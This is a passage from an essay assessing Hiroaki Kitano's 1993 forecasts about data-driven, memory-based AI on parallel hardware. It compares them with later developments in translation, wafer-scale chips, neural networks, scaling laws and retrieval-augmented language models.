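In 1993, ATR was working alongside American and European groups on speech translation for Japanese, English and German. By 2026, ordinary consumer devices could translate speech. Apple, for example, added live translation to its AirPods earphones in 2025. Kitano was right that data would matter, since such systems learned from very large collections of speech and translated text. However, they generate a translation with a neural network rather than adapting the nearest stored phrase.

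The Human Genome Project announced a finished sequence in 2003, and other researchers closed the remaining gaps by 2023. But Kitano's target was "analysis", which has no obvious end. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, predict how a change in DNA affects gene activity, but biologists still do not know what many differences between people's genomes do.

For vehicles, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. In the same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept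 driving on city streets. The target is therefore met in some cities, under conditions a human driver would find restrictive.

Kitano's entry on daily tasks covered both robots and programs. Programs are well ahead of robots, since AI agents can now do many kinds of office and software work. Robot vacuum cleaners have been common for two decades, but they do only one job. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned to have people guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

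GAIA, the Global Architecture for Information Access, was Kitano's own idea for a system that would reach every available source, including newspapers, databases, images and television, and offer summaries, translation, trend analysis and retrieval by similarity. A language model with web search does nearly all of this in 2026. It does not reach "all possible information sources" because much material is private or behind a paywall.

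GAIA is also the best test of Kitano's advice to build something simple and useful first. He expected an early version to use existing text retrieval and have little or no intelligence, and thought an intelligent version would need breakthroughs. Web search engines followed this pattern, covering a huge domain and earning money long before they could summarise an answer. The risk Kitano admitted was also real, because developers built language models separately and later combined them with search engines, rather than creating them by gradually improving search.

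His forecast about who would do the work was less accurate. Kitano argued that no single institution or country could afford significant systems on a real-world scale, so international cooperation was inevitable. The genome project supports this, but Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Waymo's cars each came from a single company or corporate group.

### The wafer

Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips. In *Wafer Scale Integration for Massively Parallel Memory-Based Reasoning*, Kitano and Yasunaga (1992) proposed leaving an 8-inch wafer whole and giving it about two million tiny processors. In the symposium paper, Kitano forecast over 70 teraflops (70 trillion calculations a second) and up to two million stored records, or about 35 million calculations a second for each record.

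To fit so many processors on the wafer, they planned to multiply and add with analog circuits, which represent numbers as electrical quantities instead of digits. These circuits take less space than digital ones but are less exact. Yasunaga and Kitano (1993), in *Robustness of the Memory-Based Reasoning Implemented by Wafer Scale Integration*, simulated the design on MBRtalk's pronunciation task. Defects and variations in the circuits had little effect, because the answer depended on many records rather than any single one. A larger database improved accuracy much more than more precise arithmetic did.

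All of this was simulation, but Moritoshi Yasunaga and colleagues at Hitachi did build a neural network. *A self-learning digital neural network using wafer-scale LSI* (Yasunaga, Masuda and colleagues, 1993) describes a system with up to 144 digital neurons on each of eight 5-inch wafers. The memory-based design by then needed 1.7 million processors per wafer, about 12,000 times as many. Its larger wafer and finer circuits would account for a factor of about 18. The remaining factor of about 650 had to come from making each processor far simpler than a neuron that could learn.

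Kitano forecast only that the wafer was feasible, and the manufacturing process he assumed did arrive in time. He also thought that stacked wafers could reach a petaflop, or 1,000 teraflops. Bell wrote in 1992 that a petaflop machine costing half a billion dollars did not look feasible by 2001. He was right about general-purpose computers, which reached a petaflop in 2008. But he was not talking about machines that do rough analog arithmetic for a single task, as Kitano's would have, so the 2008 date does not settle whether Kitano's design would have worked.

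Other wafer-scale projects give some reason for doubt. The Economist's *Computing records* says they consistently failed, either because the technology did not work or because new conventional chips were just as good.

The company Cerebras finally made the idea work for AI in 2019. Its first wafer had 400,000 cores, each with its own memory, and AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* gives 850,000 for the second. That is half the number of processors in the 1993 design, but the cores are much more capable and have far more memory. An MBRtalk record has 11 fields, so at one byte per field, two million records take 22 megabytes. The first Cerebras wafer had 18 gigabytes, enough for about 800 times as many records.

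Its purpose is different, however. Cerebras' founder Andrew Feldman told HPCwire that the company could map an entire neural network onto the wafer (quoted in AIwire, 2019). The cores calculate digitally, mostly with 16-bit numbers, rather than with the approximate analog circuits that Kitano and Yasunaga planned. Training a network involves many small changes to its weights, and very coarse arithmetic can lose these changes. A memory-based program has no such weights to train and can tolerate more error.

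### Gross National Computing Power

Kitano also suggested that an index called Gross National Computing Power could measure a country's industrial strength. Others have since taken up the idea, though not the name. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, describes computing power as an engine of economic development and reports that it rises with countries' level of development. Huawei's *Ubiquitous Computing Power* proposes computing power per person as a companion to GDP per person, though Huawei sells computers and has an interest in the comparison. According to *Computation as a National Resource*, the OECD set out to estimate the computing capacity of 37 countries.

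Current estimates often start from chips or data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The cause is industrial, as Kitano would have expected. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

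Comparing two sites does not measure national totals, which are hard to define because a data center in one country may belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third. The correlation between computing power and economic development also does not show which causes the other, since rich countries can afford more computers. The index would probably have worked as a rough sign of industrial strength, but it would have needed frequent revision. Epoch AI (October 2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

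## Did parallel hardware favour memory-based AI in the end?

Kitano argued that large amounts of data and computing would beat hand-written rules. He also argued that programs should use the data by storing cases and comparing each new case with them. In the symposium paper he treated these two claims as one, crediting the translation and census results to making memory the basis of intelligence "rather than fragile hand-crafted rules".

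Kitano's claim about data was right in most of the fields he named, but his claim about stored cases was much less accurate because neural networks became the main use of parallel hardware. AI systems later began using stored text again, mostly to aid those networks.

### The end of the Connection Machine

Hillis always meant the Connection Machine for more than stored cases. In *Danny Hillis interview* (Thiel, 2016), he said the name came from his wish to simulate connected networks of neurons and networks of linked concepts. Thinking Machines tried neural networks on it that could recognise a hammer or a pair of pliers, but Hillis called the results "pretty crude" and blamed a lack of computing power.

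Memory was also limited. According to the *Annotated PIM Bibliography* (2026), the first model, the CM-1, had up to about 65,000 processors with 4,000 bits each, or about 32 megabytes in total.

Thinking Machines then gave up the design that had suited Kitano's method. In *AI Progress, Massive Parallelism and Humility*, Geller recalls his dismay at learning in a presentation that the new CM-5 was more like a cluster of workstations. He had done most of his research on a machine with 32,000 tiny processors, but the CM-5 he could use had 32 powerful ones. Off-the-shelf chips reduced development costs, and the company needed to save money as government funding dried up after the Cold War. It filed for bankruptcy in 1994, a year after Kitano's lecture, and came back as a software company. Hillis partly blamed his own bad business decisions for the failure.

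Geller thought that human-like reasoning would need at least a million processors, and that only governments could afford them. Video game players ended up paying for much of the development of parallel hardware. A graphics processor applies the same instruction to many pieces of data at once, as the CM-2 did, and Hillis called such chips "little Connection Machines". Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has up to 16,896 simple arithmetic units, so 60 H100s can have more than a million. Like the CM-2's processors, these units are not independent.

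### Why neural networks suited the new chips

Most of the work in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer with a table of weights W turns a batch of inputs X into outputs Y:

Y = WX

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 17 billion multiplications to process a batch of 1,000 examples. These multiplications don't depend on each other, so thousands of arithmetic units can share them. Training then needs about twice that much additional work to calculate how each weight should change.

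In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on two gaming cards. Training took five to six days and used 1.2 million labelled photographs. A group of such networks won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, about seven times the memory of a full CM-1. This gap supports Hillis's explanation of the crude results.

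The idea of using parallel machines this way predates the lecture. In *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI*, Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983) compared several designs on the tasks they thought an intelligent system must perform. One task was to find the stored description that best fits a set of features, even if imperfectly. Memory-based reasoning is based on this task. They judged that machines that pass simple markers, as Kitano's SNAP program later did, would be very poor at it. They thought a machine that passed numbers would be ideal, and that their own proposal, the Boltzmann machine, would do almost as well.

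A Boltzmann machine is a network of units that are either on or off. Each unit switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−ΔE/T</sup>)

Here "energy" measures how badly the current pattern of units fits the input and the stored knowledge. ΔE is how much the energy would fall if the unit were on, and T sets how random the choice is. If T starts high and gradually falls, the network tends to settle into a pattern that fits well. It can fill in the rest of a description when given part of it.

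The machine stores a new item by changing the strengths of the connections between its units. Each strength helps to store many items, so no part of the machine holds a particular case, although the process looks like retrieval. Fahlman and colleagues expected the design to work especially well where the parts of an object make sense only in relation to each other. They admitted that it still needed large simulations.

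Learned weights were a known alternative to memory-based AI ten years before Kitano's 1993 lecture. AbeBooks' description of his 1994 book with Hendler lists neural-network vision alongside memory-based reasoning as another method that more data makes practical.

### Did the hardware pick the winner?

Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the central ideas by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them badly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in video stills. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of about the same size on three machines with graphics processors.

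On this view, the Connection Machine favoured stored cases and the graphics processor happened to favour networks. The trouble is that graphics processors are also very good at comparing cases. If a stored case *x* and a new case *q* are lists of numbers, the squared distance between them is

|x − q|² = |x|² + |q|² − 2x·q

The program can calculate |x|² for each stored case in advance. It can then calculate the last term for all the stored cases and a batch of new ones with a single matrix multiplication. Jeff Johnson, Matthijs Douze and Hervé Jégou (2017) used this method in *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs*, which describes searching collections of a billion items.

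Memory-based reasoning therefore had suitable hardware and still lost to neural networks on most tasks. A better explanation is that it had no good way to learn what to compare. MBRtalk compared letters and PACE compared words because people had chosen those features, whereas a deep network learns its own. Hooker's argument explains why neural networks took off in 2012 rather than 1990, but not why they beat memory-based reasoning. The later hardware wasn't a matter of luck either, since Google and Nvidia designed chips for neural networks after seeing that they worked.

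### Data against rules

Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known statement of something like Kitano's claim about data and computing. Sutton argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods eventually win because computing keeps getting cheaper. Both he and Kitano used chess and speech recognition as examples. But Sutton gave the credit mainly to computation, and the two general methods he named were search and learning, not storing cases.

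The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that the human effort had only shifted elsewhere. Image-recognition networks worked because their designers had built in the fact that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. People had also labelled the training images. This is a good objection to Sutton, but it is much weaker against Kitano, who had always insisted on modeling. It does count against the hope that examples would save labour, because PACE's clerks and AlexNet's labellers did a great deal of work, although it required less expertise than writing rules.

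Sutton himself said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that large language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. That seems right. People wrote most of the training text for other purposes, so developers got the knowledge without interviewing anyone.

An experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill (2001) separates Kitano's two claims. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, they tested four learning methods, one of them memory-based, on choosing between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Accuracy kept rising for all four as the training text grew to a billion words, so more data helped whether or not the program worked by comparing stored cases.

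Organised knowledge also remained in use. In 2016 Hillis told Thiel that Google ran two searches for each query, one by keyword and one through a network of linked facts. Part of that network came from Metaweb, a company Hillis had founded. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' point that parallel machines can serve symbolic reasoning too. But Metaweb filled its database largely from existing sources and volunteers' contributions, so it avoided much of the labour that Kitano objected to.

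### Scaling laws

Kitano's curves had no equation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI supplied some for language models, and two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because language is not perfectly predictable. A and B set the size of the other two terms, while α and β set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow.

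Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at 0.28. At that value, halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes about 12 times as much text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in the fit and put β at about 0.37, which lowers the multiple to about 7.

The formula supports one of Kitano's main points. If D stays fixed, the loss can never fall below E + B/D<sup>β</sup>, however large the model. More data alone is not enough either. Training needs about 6ND calculations, so computing power limits both N and D. Modeling has no term of its own because the formula describes one type of model trained in one way. A better design would change the constants.

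In the 2025 paper *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how to train models when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. Using 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), they combined several models and penalised large weights far more heavily than usual. They estimated that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match the best result this approach could reach. More computing can therefore replace some data, at least at this small scale.

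In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to study reinforcement learning, in which a language model practises problems and gets a reward for correct answers. As computing increased, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off at a ceiling. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it with less computing. Kitano had no such way to measure how much a better design helps.

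### Where stored cases survived

A memory-based program does almost no work until someone asks it a question. It learns a new case by storing it, and the case can later be removed by deleting it. A neural network does most of its work during training and doesn't keep the examples afterwards. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 60 terabytes of text, and the weights of the smallest take up 16 gigabytes. The model can answer without searching the 60 terabytes, but it has lost many of the details, and nobody can correct a fact in it by editing one entry.

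Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) put the two together in *Generalization through Memorization*. They took a trained language model and ran it over 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each position they stored the 1,024 numbers with which the network represented the preceding text, together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, the program found the 1,024 nearest stored positions and let their next words vote, with closer ones counting for more. It then mixed the vote with the network's own prediction:

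p(word) = 0.25 · p<sub>neighbours</sub>(word) + 0.75 · p<sub>network</sub>(word)

The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Adding the neighbours reduced it from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. In another test, a network trained on 100 million tokens reached 13.73 when it could retrieve from a store of three billion, which was better than the 15.17 reached by a network trained on all three billion without a store.

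This is probably the best result for Kitano's method in modern AI, though it relies on the network to measure similarity. Comparing a new position with all 103 million stored ones would take around 400 times as much arithmetic as running the network, so the program used an index that finds approximate neighbours.

Khandelwal and colleagues applied the same method to translation in 2021, which makes their work the closest modern equivalent to Kitano's. When they gave a general German-English translation system a store of examples from specialised fields such as law and medicine, its score rose by an average of 9.2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Using the store could also make the system about a hundred times slower.

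Better prediction did not mean better reasoning. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Shangyi Geng, Wenting Zhao and Alexander Rush (2024) found that adding neighbours helped on tasks that mostly need recall but hurt performance on tasks that require combining several pieces of information. The method often failed even when the search had found the right information. Cunningham and colleagues had predicted something similar thirty years earlier for tasks whose parts interact.

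Most systems now retrieve passages for the network to read, instead of counting stored words as votes. DeepMind's RETRO (Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) looked up passages in a database of two trillion tokens. It had 25 times fewer weights than GPT-3 but roughly matched it on a collection of text-prediction tests. However, Tobias Norlund and colleagues (2023) found that the gains came very largely from words that the database and the test texts had in common. Looking up a text that contains the answer is useful, but it doesn't show that a system can generalise to new cases.

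Retrieval helps most when the answer is recent, private or obscure, and when the search finds it. In *Sufficient Context*, Hailey Joren and colleagues (2025) found that Google's open model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no retrieved text, and to 66.1% when the text was on the subject but did not contain enough to answer. The passages made the model less likely to decline to answer.

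The search itself also has limits. Orion Weller and colleagues (2025) proved that if a system represents each document as a list of numbers of fixed length, some combinations of documents can never be the nearest matches to any query. They built a test of 50,000 short documents with questions as simple as who likes apples. The top 100 results from the best systems of this kind included fewer than 20% of the right documents, and older keyword search did far better.

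Pure memory-based reasoning has not quite died out. Antal van den Bosch, whose pronunciation work with Daelemans built on Stanfill and Waltz's, published *Memory-based Language Models* with colleagues in 2025. Their program OLIFANT predicts the next token from stored examples and improves steadily as the store grows. They compared it with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, both already very old. OLIFANT runs entirely on ordinary processors, so even this descendant of the Connection Machine programs no longer needs parallel hardware.

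### Did the lecture influence any of this?

There is little sign that the papers by Khandelwal and Borgeaud and their colleagues descend from memory-based reasoning, though they resemble it. They do not appear to cite Kitano or Waltz, and they build mainly on recent neural-network research. Geller cited both men in the 1990s, but as fellow researchers in parallel knowledge representation, a field that relied on the hand-built knowledge Kitano wanted to avoid.

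The Connection Machine may have had more influence than the lecture. Its basic method was to send one function to every processor, each with its own piece of data, and then combine the results. Danny Hillis, who designed the machine, said this is now called MapReduce, the method Google made famous for processing the web. He also said that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been an early Connection Machine programmer. Hillis has an interest in claiming the connection, and the shared method doesn't prove that MapReduce came from his machine.

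### What Kitano has said since

Kitano soon moved on from memory-based reasoning. By the mid-1990s, his web page listed his research subject as the "emergence and evolution of intelligence", with a focus on how nervous systems develop. He later helped found systems biology. His official biography, Sony CSL's *Hiroaki Kitano*, says he won the 1993 award for "large-scale data-driven AI systems on massively parallel computers" and does not mention stored cases.

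Kitano returned to this argument in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), which cites the lecture. He wrote that "computing power, memory, and learning" had proved to be the winning formula against sophisticated heuristics, with learning now replacing modeling as the third ingredient. Chess supports this formula less well than his account suggests. He listed a record of all past games and a learning mechanism among the critical features, but Deep Blue relied mainly on search and a largely hand-made evaluation.

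The article also reuses a diagram from the lecture. It shows an irregular shape on a chart with two features, each divided into low, middle and high. The condition "both features are in the middle" covers most of the shape, but misses part of it and includes areas outside it. In 2016 Kitano applied the diagram to medical diagnosis, where he thought coarse categories lead to mistakes, and hoped deep learning would find better features. In 1993 he had relied on people to choose the features.

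In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), Kitano left memory out of the formula, writing that massive computing and machine learning were the key to Deep Blue and AlphaGo. He also took AlphaGo Zero's success without human games as evidence for exploring every possibility instead of starting from what people already know. *AI as a Scientist*, the companion page to a TED talk, includes data again. There Kitano names the principles as "massive data, massive computing, and proper AI architecture", which is almost the 1993 list, with "architecture" in place of "modeling". Sony CSL's *Hiroaki Kitano* (2026) announced the release of his TED AI Vienna 2025 talk, "Let AI Be a Scientist".

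Kitano's current goal is to build, by 2050, a system that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by generating and testing enormous numbers of hypotheses. He recognised that science is harder than Go in at least three ways: the possibilities may be infinite, the recorded knowledge is often inaccurate, and testing an idea can take a slow and expensive experiment. To handle unreliable papers, he proposed keeping many rival networks of facts, each internally consistent, and revising them as new evidence arrives. He drew on belief revision and non-monotonic reasoning, the kind of formal logic that had filled whole sessions at the 1993 conference.
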